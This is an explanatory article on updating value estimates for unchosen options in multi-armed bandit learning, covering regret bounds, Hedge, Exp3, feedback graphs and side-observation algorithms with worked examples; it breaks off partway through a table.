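# Updating value estimates for unchosen options in bandit learning

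## The bandit problem and what it means to update an option that was not chosen

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among a fixed set of options whose payoffs the chooser does not know in advance. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the original motivation was medical trials, in which a doctor picks one of several treatments for each new patient and sees how that patient fares. Websites now face the same problem when they pick a headline or an advertisement for each visitor.

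In the basic bandit problem, a learner has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each option's rewards come from its own distribution, which stays the same from round to round, so each option has a fixed mean reward. The learner sees only the reward of the option it picked, which is called bandit feedback. The reward another option would have given in that round is its forgone outcome, which normally stays hidden.

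The learner uses the rewards it sees to keep a value estimate for each option, which is its current guess at the option's mean reward. A counterfactual update is any change to the value estimate of an option that the learner did not choose in that round. Such updates can save the learner a lot of trial and error, but they can also preserve a mistake that ordinary learning would have corrected.

### Two headlines

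Suppose a news site has two headlines for the same story. Headline A gets a click from 50% of visitors and headline B from 60%, but the editors do not know these rates. A click gives a reward of 1 and no click gives a reward of 0.

The standard measure of how well the site does is regret, the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best single option. If M is the highest mean reward and μ(aₜ) is the mean reward of the option picked in round t, then

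R(T) = M·T − Σ μ(aₜ), summed over rounds 1 to T.

A site that shows A to 30 of its first 100 visitors has a regret of 30 × 0.1 = 3 clicks. The formula uses means, so a lucky run of clicks on A does not reduce the regret.

The ordinary update changes one estimate per round. After the site shows headline A and sees reward r, it sets

Q(A) ← Q(A) + α(r − Q(A)),

where Q(A) is the value estimate and α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, and the estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward. Say both estimates start at 0.5 and α is 0.2. A click on A moves Q(A) to 0.6. If the next visitor sees A and does not click, Q(A) falls to 0.48. Q(B) is 0.5 before, between and after. With α = 1/n, where n counts how often the site has shown A, the rule reproduces the plain average of A's rewards. With a constant α, recent rewards weigh more and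 the estimate never quite settles. In neither case does Q(B) move, however many visitors see A.

### Why the learner has to explore

The obvious policy is the greedy one, which always picks the option with the highest estimate. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes the classic way it fails. The learner tries each option once, and the best option happens to return 0 while a worse one returns 1. The worse option's average then stays above 0, so the learner never tries the best option again.

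With the two headlines, this happens with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. When it does, the site loses 0.1 clicks per visitor forever, or 1,000 clicks over 10,000 visitors. This is called linear regret because the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. More data does not help, because the site collects data only about A.

So the learner has to explore, which means sometimes picking an option that does not look best. Three rules for doing this recur throughout the literature.

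The simplest rule is ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the learner picks the option with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks at random. If ε stays fixed, the random picks lose reward on average in every round, so regret is again linear. Shrinking ε over time fixes that, and on the schedule that Slivkins analyses, regret grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, gives a schedule that shrinks ε faster and achieves logarithmic regret, but setting it requires a known lower bound on the gap between the best option and the runner-up. ε-greedy also explores inefficiently because its exploration does not shift towards the better-performing options, as *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) points out.

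Optimistic selection can shift to an option with a lower average reward. The learner computes an upper confidence bound (UCB) for each option and picks the option with the highest bound. The bound is the option's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as n, the number of times the option has been chosen, grows. An option can therefore be picked because its average is high or because the learner has tried it few times. In Slivkins's version the bonus is √(2 log T / n). Take T = 100, and suppose a site has shown option A 90 times with an average of 0.52 and option B 10 times with an average of 0.45. The bonuses are 0.32 for A and 0.96 for B, so the bounds are 0.84 and 1.41, and the site shows B.

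Thompson sampling, which goes back to the first paper on bandits in 1933, explores through random draws instead of a bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each option's mean reward, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest value. An option the learner knows little about has a wide distribution, so it gets picked fairly often.

Both UCB and Thompson sampling keep regret to the order of √(KT log T). Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of options, regret after a million rounds is about 1,000 at that rate and about 10,000 at the ε-greedy rate. Slivkins also proves that no algorithm with only bandit feedback and no prior knowledge of how the options relate can beat √(KT), up to a constant, on every problem. An algorithm needs extra information to do better, and counterfactual updates are how it uses that information.

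UCB and Thompson sampling use the count n as well as the estimate, so a counterfactual update can change the estimate and also make the learner more certain of it. Suppose the site adds 90 borrowed data points to headline B's record and counts each one in full. B's bonus drops from 0.96 to 0.30. Even if its average stays at 0.45, its upper confidence bound falls to 0.75, and the site shows A. If the borrowed data are wrong, the site is then less likely to discover the error, because the smaller bonus gives it less reason to show B.

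### Where the new number can come from

An unchosen estimate needs some number to move towards. There are four places to get one.

The learner may see the outcomes of the options it did not choose. An investor who buys one stock in the morning can look up in the evening how all the others did. Slivkins also describes a case in which the learner finds out only some of these outcomes. If a customer buys at one price, the shop can infer that the same customer would have bought at any lower price, but it can't be certain about higher ones.

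The learner may reweight the rewards it observed. For example, a shop that puts up its second window display on one randomly chosen day in five can multiply the sales from those days by five to estimate what it would have sold with the display up every day. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Zhou, 2015) gives the general form, in which the learner divides the observed reward by the probability p with which it chose that option, and enters 0 for every option it did not choose. For headline B with p = 0.2, the average entry is 0.2 × (0.6 / 0.2) + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, which is B's true mean. The zeros also count as counterfactual updates, although each one looks odd on its own.

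A learner may assume that the options are related. Two drugs that share an ingredient are likely to work or fail for similar reasons, so a doctor who has seen one fail will revise their estimate of the other. This example is from *Multi-Armed Bandits with Correlated Arms* (Gupta, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2019).

A learner may also use a model to estimate the reward of an option it did not choose. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict, from a user's past clicks, whether that user would have clicked on the articles the site did not show. For instance, a reader of technology news probably would not have opened a recap of local sport.

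### Related means and related outcomes

"The options are related" can mean two different things, and an update that is sound under one meaning can be wrong under the other.

In the first meaning, the mean rewards are related. Suppose we know that the two click rates add up to 1.1, but not which headline has which rate. Each time the site shows A and gets reward r, it can move Q(B) towards 1.1 − r, which is 0.1 after a click and 1.1 after no click. Neither number is a reward B can give, or a guess at what this visitor would have done with B. But the average of 1.1 − r is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, which is B's mean. The update works even if each visitor's reactions to the two headlines are independent. Slivkins and colleagues note that two options with a known sum are one of the cases in which the greedy policy succeeds.

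In the second meaning the outcomes within a round are related: a visitor who would click on A is more likely, or less likely, to click on B. This alone does not settle which option is better. Gupta and colleagues show it with a pair of options for which the learner knows two facts. When option 1 pays 0, option 2 would have paid at most 0.7 on average, and when option 1 pays 1, option 2 would have paid at most 0.4 on average. They then write down two joint distributions that both fit these facts:

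| | Mean of option 1 | Mean of option 2 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.6 | 0.4 | Option 1 |
| Second distribution | 0.4 | 0.5 | Option 2 |

The learner can test a claim about means from its own play by choosing both options often enough and comparing their averages, but it can't test a claim about outcomes in the same round, because under bandit feedback it never sees two outcomes from one round. Gupta and colleagues therefore get this knowledge from experts instead, or from surveys in which the same people rate every option.

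### Bias and variance

The expected squared error of a value estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Bias and variance describe the estimates that would result from repeating the whole learning process many times. Bias is the difference between the average of these estimates and the true mean, and variance measures how widely they scatter around their own average.

If the site shows B to ten visitors and averages the clicks, the estimate is unbiased and has variance 0.24 / 10 = 0.024, for a typical error of about 0.15. The gap between the headlines is only 0.1, so ten visitors are far too few to tell them apart. Reweighting is also unbiased, but noisier. With p = 0.2, a single entry is either 0 or 5, and its variance is 2.64, eleven times that of one directly observed click.

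Predictions tend to have the opposite fault. Pershin and colleagues consider an estimate built from n real rewards and m predictions, where each prediction has weight w and is off by b on average. They put the estimate's bias on the order of m·w·b / (n + m·w). For example, suppose we combine the rewards from the ten real visitors for B with predictions from a model that always predicts a click rate of 0.4, which is 0.2 too low, and give each prediction a weight of 0.1.

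| Data in B's record | Average estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real rewards | 0.60 | 0.024 |
| 10 real rewards, 90 predictions | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| 10 real rewards, 900 predictions | 0.42 | 0.033 |

Adding 90 biased predictions improves the estimate of B, because they reduce the variance by more than they add in squared bias. Adding 900 makes the estimate worse than using no predictions and pushes it below A's true mean of 0.5. A learner that keeps showing A while collecting predictions about B will reach the third row, because it keeps adding predictions without getting any more real data on B.

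### When an update is valid

In all of these updates, the number the learner uses must either equal, on average, the reward the unchosen option would have given, or be a bound that the learner treats as a bound.

"On average" means averaged over the randomness in the rewards and, for reweighting, over the randomness in the learner's own choices. The number need not be right in any single round, as 1.1 − r shows. Reweighting is right on average if the learner knows its choice probabilities and none of them is zero. An assumed relation gives numbers that are right on average if the relation is true. A model's predictions are right on average if the model's errors cancel out, which can't be taken for granted.

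People seem to lower their estimate of an unchosen option when the chosen one pays, even if the two are unrelated. In *Computational mechanisms underlying latent value updating of unchosen actions* (Ben-Artzi, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), 178 participants chose repeatedly between two cards out of a set of four, and each card's chance of paying drifted independently of the others. When a card they had just passed over came back alongside a card that had not been on offer the round before, participants picked the passed-over card 43% of the time if their previous choice had paid and 49% if it had not. The figures were 45% and 51% in a second group of 49, whose instructions stressed that the cards were unrelated and who took a quiz on the point. Participants who relied more on each card's own record chose more accurately (a correlation of 0.31).

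The second half of the condition concerns deliberate overestimates. In the example from Gupta and colleagues, 0.7 and 0.4 are pseudo-rewards, which are known upper bounds on one option's expected reward given the reward seen from another. Suppose the learner has chosen option 1 many times and its average reward is 0.6. The average pseudo-reward of option 2 is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52. Option 2's mean cannot be above 0.52, so it cannot be the best option and the learner doesn't need to try it. If option 1 averages 0.4 instead, the bound on option 2 is 0.58, so option 2 could still be the best.

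The 0.52 is still not an estimate of option 2's mean, which is 0.4 in the first distribution. Confusing the bound with an estimate matters most when the bound is loose. Where nothing is known, Gupta and colleagues fill in the highest possible reward, here 1, and their algorithm then behaves exactly like an ordinary bandit algorithm. If a learner instead treated that 1 as an observed reward, it would record the highest possible reward for option 2 every time it chose option 1.

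## Seeing the outcome of every option

Counterfactual updates are easiest under full information, where the learner sees after each choice what reward every option gave or would have given. It can then apply the ordinary update to all its estimates at once. Suppose the estimates for A and B are both 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2, and the learner picks A. If A gives a reward of 0 and B would have given 1, Q(A) falls to 0.4 and Q(B) rises to 0.6. Because the learner observed B's outcome, it can update Q(B) without reweighting outcomes, assuming a relation between the options, or relying on a model.

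The learner still has to decide how far to trust past rewards, which depends on how the rewards are generated. If each option has a fixed mean, past rewards are a good guide to future ones. They may not be in the stock market, where other investors exploit any regularity until it disappears (Seldin, 2025, in the textbook *Machine Learning*). The strongest guarantees therefore assume only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so they hold even if an opponent who knows the learner's method chose the rewards.

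When the options have no fixed means, regret is instead the total reward of the single option that turned out best over the T rounds, minus the learner's total reward.

### Why following the leader can fail

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that follow the leader, the obvious rule of picking the option with the highest total reward so far, can earn nothing even with only two options. Suppose the learner starts with A, and in round 1 A gives 0 and B gives 0.5. From then on, A gives 1 and B gives 0 in even rounds, and the reverse in odd rounds. B leads after round 1, so the learner picks B in round 2 and gets 0. A then leads, so the learner picks A in round 3 and gets 0 again. This pattern repeats, so after 100 rounds the learner has 0, while always picking A would have earned 50.

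Every deterministic rule has this weakness. An opponent who can predict the learner's choice can set that option's reward to 0 and all the others to 1. Over T rounds the learner then earns nothing, while some option that it picked in at most half the rounds earns at least T/2. So the learner still has to randomise, even though it no longer needs random choices to gather information.

### The Hedge algorithm

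Hedge, also known as exponential weights, picks at random but favours options that have paid well. The learner sets a learning rate η and keeps a running total S(a) for each option a, starting at 0. In each round it does the following:

1. It gives every option a the weight exp(η·S(a)).
2. It divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which gives each option a probability.
3. It picks an option with those probabilities and receives its reward.
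4. It looks at the rewards of all the options and adds each one to that option's total.

Step 4 contains the counterfactual update. Dividing S(a) by the number of rounds so far gives the option's plain average, the value estimate from the previous section.

In an example from Hartline, rewards are 0 or 1 and the learning rate is ln 2, about 0.69, so an option's weight doubles each time its reward is 1. Option A has a reward of 1 in the first two rounds, and option B does in the next two.

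| Round | Weights of A and B | Probabilities of A and B | Option that pays | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | A | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | A | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4/5, 1/5 | B | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | B | 0.33 |

The learner's expected total is 1.7. Choosing the same option every round would have earned 2, whichever option it was, so the expected regret is 0.3. With a learning rate close to zero, the learner would have stayed near even odds and earned about 2. But it would still have earned about 2 if A had paid in all four rounds, whereas the doubling rule would have earned 2.86. A very high learning rate turns Hedge into follow the leader.

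The best learning rate comes from a short proof about W, the sum of all the weights. W starts at K because each of the K weights starts at 1. At the end, W is at least exp(η·S\*), where S\* is the best option's total reward, because that option's weight is one of the terms in the sum.

In each round, W grows by a factor equal to the average of exp(η·r) over the learner's own choice probabilities. A standard result called Hoeffding's lemma caps this factor at exp(η·g + η²/8), where g is the reward the learner expects in that round. Write G for the learner's expected total over all T rounds. Multiplying the caps together gives

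exp(η·S\*) ≤ K · exp(η·G + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms, dividing by η and rearranging gives

S\* − G ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is the expected regret. The first term on the right is large if the learner reacts too slowly, and the second is large if the learner reacts too strongly. Their sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln K / T), which gives a bound of √(T ln K / 2).

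*Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) states that the bound is multiplied by B when rewards range from 0 to B instead of from 0 to 1. If T isn't known in advance, the learner can restart Hedge at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time with a learning rate suited to the next stretch. Seldin shows that this multiplies the bound by at most about 3.4.

No algorithm can improve on Hedge's guarantee by more than a vanishing fraction when K and T are large. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every learner then earns T/2 on average, but the luckiest of the K options earns about √(T ln K / 2) more, so that is the learner's expected regret. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree even on the constant factor, which is unusual.

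### What it costs to see only one reward

The number of options barely matters to Hedge, because K enters only through its logarithm, whereas the √(KT) limit under bandit feedback grows with the square root of K. The standard algorithm for bandit feedback is Exp3, which runs Hedge on observed outcomes that it has reweighted by their choice probabilities, and Seldin proves a bound of √(2KT ln K) for it. With 100 options and 10,000 rounds the guarantees are:

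| Algorithm | What the learner sees | Bound on regret | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | All 100 rewards | 152 | 0.015 |
| Exp3 | One reward | 3,035 | 0.30 |

These are worst-case figures, and either algorithm may lose much less on an ordinary problem. Still, Exp3's bound takes 4 million rounds to fall to 0.015 per round, 400 times as many as Hedge's. With 10,000 options instead of 100, Hedge's bound rises only to 215, while Exp3's rises to about 43,000. The Exp3 bound then guarantees nothing, since a learner can't lose more than 10,000 in 10,000 rounds.

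The ratio of 3,035 to 152 is 20, or 2√K. The factor of 2 comes from the proofs. Hoeffding's lemma halves the bound for Hedge from 303 to 152, but that step does not work for Exp3. The remaining factor of 10 is √K, which comes from bandit feedback.

*From Bandits to Experts* (Mannor and Shamir, 2011) gives the usual intuition that a bandit learner with K options gets only 1/K of the information that a full-information learner gets. With 100 options and 10,000 rounds, a full-information learner sees 10,000 outcomes for each option, while a bandit learner that divides its choices evenly sees 100. If the rewards are coin flips, the typical error of an average is 0.005 for the first learner and 0.05 for the second. The first can therefore easily detect an option that is better by 0.05, but the second cannot reliably distinguish that advantage from chance.

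In the algebra, the factor comes from the variance of the reweighted entries. Seldin uses a single inequality for both algorithms, which bounds regret by

(ln K)/η + (η/2)·V.

Here V is the sum, over all rounds and options, of the probability of choosing the option times the square of the number the learner enters for it. Under full information, every entry is at most 1 and the probabilities sum to 1, so each round adds at most 1 and V is at most T. Under bandit feedback, an option with probability p can get an entry as large as 1/p, but only with probability p, so the squared entry is at most 1/p on average. Multiplying by p gives at most 1 per option, so the K options can add up to K per round, and V can reach KT. With the best choice of η, the bound is √(2V ln K), so the extra factor of K in V increases the bound by a factor of √K.

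### Fixed means and no exploration

In the coin-flip example every option has a mean of 0.5, so every learner has zero regret when measured against the highest mean, as in the previous section. The √(T ln K / 2) comes entirely from comparing the learner with whichever option happened to do best. When means are fixed and regret is measured against the highest mean, full information gives a much stronger result, which the learner can get by following the leader.

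Unlike the greedy site choosing between two headlines, a learner with full information keeps seeing the better option's outcomes even while it picks the worse one, so the effect of an unlucky start fades.

How fast it wears off depends on the gap Δ between the two means. Let D be the better option's reward minus the worse option's reward in a given round. D lies between −1 and 1 and has mean Δ. After n rounds, the learner picks the worse option only if the average of D so far is zero or less, which puts it at least Δ below its mean. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of independent values strays that far, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−nΔ²/2). Each wrong pick costs Δ on average. Adding up the cost over all rounds, without end, gives

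regret ≤ Δ · (1 + e^(−Δ²/2) + e^(−2Δ²/2) + …) = Δ / (1 − e^(−Δ²/2)) ≈ **2/Δ**.

The series is geometric, so its sum is finite and the learner has bounded regret. For Δ = 0.2, the bound is about 10 however many rounds there are. The rounds must be independent of one another, but the two outcomes within a round may be related in any way. The learner does not need to know Δ. With more than two options, the bound has one such term for each option worse than the best.

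For the two headlines, where Δ is 0.1, the bound is 20 clicks, but it is loose. If visitors' reactions to the two headlines are independent, the expected loss is about 2.5 clicks under a normal approximation, compared with the 1,000 that the greedy site could lose under bandit feedback.

With fixed means, follow the leader also does better than Hedge. With two options, a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's recommended learning rate is about 0.024, which moves the learner towards the better option so gradually that it loses about 30 on the way. Hedge is still the safer choice when the means may change.

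Under bandit feedback, no algorithm can keep regret bounded on every problem with fixed means. Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet (2018), in *Bandits with Side Observations*, note that regret grows at best logarithmically in T. The table uses Seldin's bound for UCB1, an upper-confidence-bound rule, with two options and a gap of 0.2 between their means.

| Rounds | Follow the leader, full information | UCB1, bandit feedback |
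|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 277 |
| 1 million | 10 | 415 |
| 100 million | 10 | 553 |

The logarithm comes from the loss incurred while checking which option is better. A learner that wrongly gives up on the better option loses Δ in every remaining round. To keep that expected loss small, it has to reduce the chance of this mistake to about 1/T, which takes on the order of (ln T)/Δ² observations of the worse option. Under bandit feedback, the learner loses Δ for each of those observations, so its total loss is on the order of (ln T)/Δ. Under full information, it can observe the worse option without choosing it, so these observations add no loss.

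When means are fixed, a learner that sees all K rewards each round has bounded regret. An exercise in Seldin shows that regret is also bounded if the learner sees only one reward per round but can observe any option, whichever one it picks. A bandit learner's regret grows logarithmically only because it has to pick an option to see its reward, and Degenne and colleagues prove that even rare free observations are enough to remove the logarithm.

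### When a revealed outcome counts

All these guarantees treat the rewards as a table with a row for each option and a column for each round. The learner picks one cell per column and then sees the whole column. The number revealed for an unchosen option must therefore be the reward the learner would have received by choosing it in that round. The learner's choice also must not change the other rewards in that round or any later one. If the means are fixed and the learner follows the leader, the revealed numbers only need to have the right mean, even if individual numbers are wrong.

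Small investments in a large market nearly meet the full condition. In Slivkins's example, the investor who looks up every stock in the evening invests only $1 a day. An order that small can't move a price, so a stock the investor passed over would have closed at the same price if they had bought it. Trading costs make a small difference, which the investor can subtract equally from every stock's return. Seldin also uses the stock market as the classic example of full information, provided the investments are small.

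A large order breaks the condition because the buying itself pushes the price up. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured this effect for all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, using eight years of records that cover every trading account. The price move was about 0.84 times the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of its daily price change) times roughly the square root of the order's share of the day's trading volume (the average exponent was 0.489). *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports the same square-root relation for Apple, the most heavily traded US stock, so an order that is a large part of the day's trading moves the price even in a big market.

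Suppose a fund buys stock X and passes over stock Y, which has a daily volatility of 2% and closes 0.25% up. The record shows a gain of 0.25% for Y. If the fund had bought a tenth of Y's daily volume, its order would have pushed the price up by about 0.84 × √0.1 × 2%, or 0.53%. Assume this effect grows along the same square-root curve while the fund is buying and disappears once it stops. The fund would then have paid about 0.35% above the starting price on average and lost about 0.1% by the close.

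Collecting more data does not correct this error, because the error has the same sign every day. It also affects the options unequally, since only the return on X, the stock the fund bought, includes the cost of the fund's own buying. If the two stocks are equally good, the one the fund did not buy will keep appearing to do better. The fund can make the returns comparable by subtracting an estimated impact from the return of every stock it passed over, but each "revealed" outcome is then partly a prediction.

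## Choices that reveal the outcomes of some other options

In many problems the learner sees the outcomes of some, but not all, of the options it did not choose. Caron, Kveton and colleagues (2012), in *Leveraging Side Observations in Stochastic Bandits*, describe a seller who offers one user of a social network a discount on a film. The offer appears on the user's page, where friends react to it, so the seller also learns which friends would have accepted.

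Mannor and Shamir represent such problems with a feedback graph, which has a point for each option and an arrow from option i to option j if choosing i reveals the outcome of j. The graph contains every possible arrow under full information, and only an arrow from each option to itself under bandit feedback.

A revealed outcome updates its option's estimate just as it does under full information. But the learner's choices now determine which options' outcomes it sees more often.

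### Two ways to measure a graph

The independence number α is the size of the largest set of options in which no option reveals another's outcome. Suppose 100 options fall into ten groups of ten, and choosing any option reveals the outcomes of its whole group. Such a set can contain only one option from each group, so α is 10. If every option reveals all the outcomes, α is 1, and if each reveals only its own, α is 100.

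The clique-partition number is the smallest number of groups into which the options can be split so that each option reveals all the others in its group. In the example it is also 10. It is never smaller than α, because two unlinked options can't share a group, but it can be larger. If five options form a ring, each linked to its two neighbours, at most two of them are mutually unlinked, so α is 2. No group can hold more than two options, so the clique-partition number is 3.

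The gap can be much wider. If each pair of K options is linked at random with a fixed probability, α grows only as the logarithm of K, while the clique-partition number grows at least as fast as K / log K. The simplest method splits the options into cliques, runs Hedge inside each one, and uses Exp3 to choose among them. Mannor and Shamir bound its regret by 4√(c · ln K · T), where c is the number of cliques used and so is at least the clique-partition number.

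### The ELP algorithm

Mannor and Shamir's better algorithm, ELP, needs no groups. The name stands for "Exponentially-weighted algorithm with Linear Programming". It gives every option the same starting weight and then repeats these steps:

1. It sets the probability of each option i to p(i) = (1 − γ) · w(i)/W + γ · s(i). Here w(i) is the option's weight, W is the sum of the weights, γ is the share of exploration, and the s(i) are exploration probabilities that add up to 1.
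2. It picks an option with these probabilities and sees the outcomes that the choice reveals.
3. For each option j it adds up the probabilities of all the options that would have revealed j, including j itself. This sum, P(j), is the total chance of seeing j's outcome in that round.
4. It enters reward / P(j) for each option whose outcome it saw, and 0 for every other option.
5. It multiplies each weight by exp(β · entry), where β is the learning rate.

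As in ordinary reweighting, dividing a reward by the chance of seeing it makes the estimate correct on average. Suppose the learner picks A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.3, and picking B also reveals A's reward. The learner then sees A's reward with probability P(A) = 0.4, so it records a reward of 1 as 2.5. If it divided by 0.1 instead, it would record 10 in 40% of rounds and 0 in the rest, so its estimates would average 4 for an option whose reward is always 1.

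The link also makes the entries less noisy. If an option always gives a reward of 1, its entry is 2.5 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 1.5. Without the link, the entry would be 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the variance would be 9.

The linear program in the name chooses the exploration probabilities s(i) to maximize the smallest probability that an exploratory choice reveals any given option. If one option is linked to all the others, the program puts all the exploration on that option. In the example with ten groups, it gives each group a total of 1/10, so each exploratory choice reveals any given option with probability 1/10. Without links, the highest probability the learner could guarantee for every option would be 1/100.

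The program can always reach at least 1/α. Exploring each member of a largest set of unlinked options with probability 1/α is enough, because every option outside the set is linked to some member. Otherwise it could join the set and make it larger.

### How much regret the links save

Under bandit feedback, the extra factor of K in the regret analysis came from V, the sum over rounds and options of the choice probability times the squared entry. With links, an option's squared entry is at most 1/P(j) on average, so each round adds at most the sum of p(j)/P(j) to V on average. In a group of ten, every option's P(j) is the group's total probability, so the ten ratios add up to 1, and the sum over ten groups is 10.

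For any graph with two-way links, the sum is at most α. Mannor and Shamir show that when two linked options both have some probability, moving all of it to the right one of the two never lowers the sum. Repeating this leaves probability only on options that aren't linked to each other. Each of them contributes exactly 1, and there are at most α of them.

The bound they state for ELP is √(3 ln K · αT). For 100 options and 10,000 rounds it gives:

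| Links | α | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| All options linked | 1 | 372 |
| Ten groups of ten | 10 | 1,175 |
| No links | 100 | 3,717 |

The two terms in their proof add up to twice this amount at the learning rate they choose, so they seem to have dropped a factor of 2. The figures still hold for an algorithm closely related to ELP, a version of Exp3 that works with losses (1 minus the reward), divides each revealed loss by P(j) and does no extra exploration. For this version, the inequality that Seldin uses for Hedge and Exp3 gives √(2 ln K · αT), or 303, 960 and 3,035.

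Mannor and Shamir also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below 0.06√(αT) when T is at least 374α³. An adversary can confine the good rewards to α unlinked options, which leaves the learner with an ordinary bandit problem on those options. Both this lower bound and the ELP bound grow with √(αT), but with α = 10 and a million rounds, the lower bound is 190 and the ELP bound is 11,754.

α can be large even when there are many links. Suppose one option reveals everything and the other 99 reveal only themselves. Then α is 99, and Mannor and Shamir conclude that the revealing option is of essentially no help, because the adversary can make it give no reward. To detect a gap of Δ, the learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² observations of each option. Getting them through the revealing option loses about 1/Δ² in total reward, while trying all K options directly loses about K/Δ, which is less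 when Δ is below 1/K. The hardest gap for a bandit learner is about √(K/T), which falls below 1/K once T exceeds K³, here a million rounds. In shorter runs the revealing option can still be worth using.

One-way links were harder to analyse. If 100 options are in a row and each reveals itself and every option after it, any two of them have a link in one direction, so α is 1. But a group needs links in both directions, so the clique-partition number is 100. Mannor and Shamir's guarantee for one-way links uses the clique-partition number, so here it is no better than having no links. Within a few years, later algorithms had guarantees that use α instead. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) describes one of them, Exp3.G, whose regret is of order √(αT) · ln(KT) even when links run one way.

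First-order bounds had the same gap until 2026. These bounds replace T with L\*, the total loss of the best option, so they are tighter when that option rarely fails. *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of order √(αL\*) + α, ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound for such graphs was of order √((κ+1)L\*), where κ is the clique-partition number. If the best option in the row of 100 has an average reward of 0.99, L\* is about 100 over 10,000 rounds. The new bound is then about 11 and the old one about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

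One algorithm picks an option less often if its outcome is rarely visible. An option's visibility depends on the choice probabilities, so the algorithm adjusts them repeatedly until the probabilities and visibilities are consistent. It requires a fixed graph showing which options reveal the outcomes of others, and the learner must know this graph in advance.

### Random rewards

When each option has a fixed mean, the learner can use upper confidence bounds. Caron and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-N, picks the option with the highest bound, then updates the average and count of every option whose outcome it saw. An option's bonus therefore shrinks with the number of times the learner has seen its outcome, even if the learner has rarely picked that option.

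The regret bound for UCB-N splits the options into groups whose members reveal each other's outcomes. Each group contributes 8 ln T times its largest gap divided by the square of its smallest gap. The best option can form its own group, which adds nothing to this sum. In the example with ten groups of ten, if the best option is better than each of the others by 0.2, the bound over a million rounds is about 55,000 for ordinary UCB1 and about 5,600 for UCB-N. The improvement is smaller if a group mixes large and small gaps. But the bound holds for every way of grouping the options, including one option per group, so it is never worse than the bound for UCB1.

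Caron and colleagues show that even when options are linked, regret must still grow with ln T unless every option is linked to a best one. In that case, the learner can observe the outcomes of all the others while picking only best options, much as it can under full information.

UCB-N and a variant called UCB-MaxN were tested on data from Flixster, a site where users rate films, and on a Facebook network of 14,000 users. Each user was an option, and an offer earned a reward of 1 if the user's predicted rating for the film was above 3.5 stars. On dense networks, UCB-N's regret per step was between 2.2 and 14 times lower than UCB1's. UCB-MaxN did better still. It finds the option with the highest upper confidence bound, then picks whichever of that option and its neighbours has the highest average reward so far. Any of these choices reveals the reward of the option with the highest bound,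 so UCB-MaxN can learn about that option while choosing one with a higher estimated reward. On the full Flixster network, its regret was 33% lower than UCB-N's.

Choosing one option may also give only a noisy reading of another option's outcome. *Asymptotically-Optimal Gaussian Bandits with Side Observations* (Atsidakou, Papadigenopoulos and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2022) studies a setting where choosing option i gives a noisy reading of every option j, and the learner knows how noisy each reading is. The learner weights each reading by 1 divided by the variance of its noise, so four readings with a standard deviation of 2 count as much as one with a standard deviation of 1.

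It is hard to decide which options to pick for the information they reveal. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0 but reveals the rewards of all the others, the best option gives 0.5 on average, and the rest give 0.3. If there are nine of these worse options, picking each of them once loses 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 in expected reward compared with picking the best option every time, while picking the revealing option once loses 0.5. If there are only two, picking each of them once loses less, 0.4. An ordinary UCB rule does not account for this difference, because its bonus for an option depends only on the uncertainty about that option.

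Atsidakou and colleagues use a linear program to find the choices that gather enough information with the least regret, and prove that this minimum is a lower limit on regret in the long run. The program depends on the gaps, which are unknown at first, so their algorithm estimates them as it goes. It explores options in the proportions given by the program's solution and otherwise picks the option that looks best. As T grows, its regret matches the limit. They were the first to achieve this for arbitrary noise levels.

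For adversarial rewards, *Online learning with noisy side observations* (Kocák, Neu and Valko, 2026) weights each link by its quality and obtains regret of order √(α\*T), where α\* is a version of the independence number that accounts for these weights.

### Options that hide their own outcome

So far, choosing an option has always revealed at least its own outcome. Alon and colleagues study problems where some options do not reveal theirs. In one of their examples, a police officer stands in one of K places each day and gets a reward of 1 for preventing a crime there. Criminals who see the officer leave unnoticed, so the officer doesn't learn the reward for the chosen place. The evening report lists the crimes committed everywhere else, so the officer does learn what the reward would have been in each of those places.

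They sort feedback graphs into three classes. The rates below ignore logarithms and hold when T is at least K³.

| Class | What the learner can see | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly observable | Every option either reveals itself or is revealed by all the others | √(αT) |
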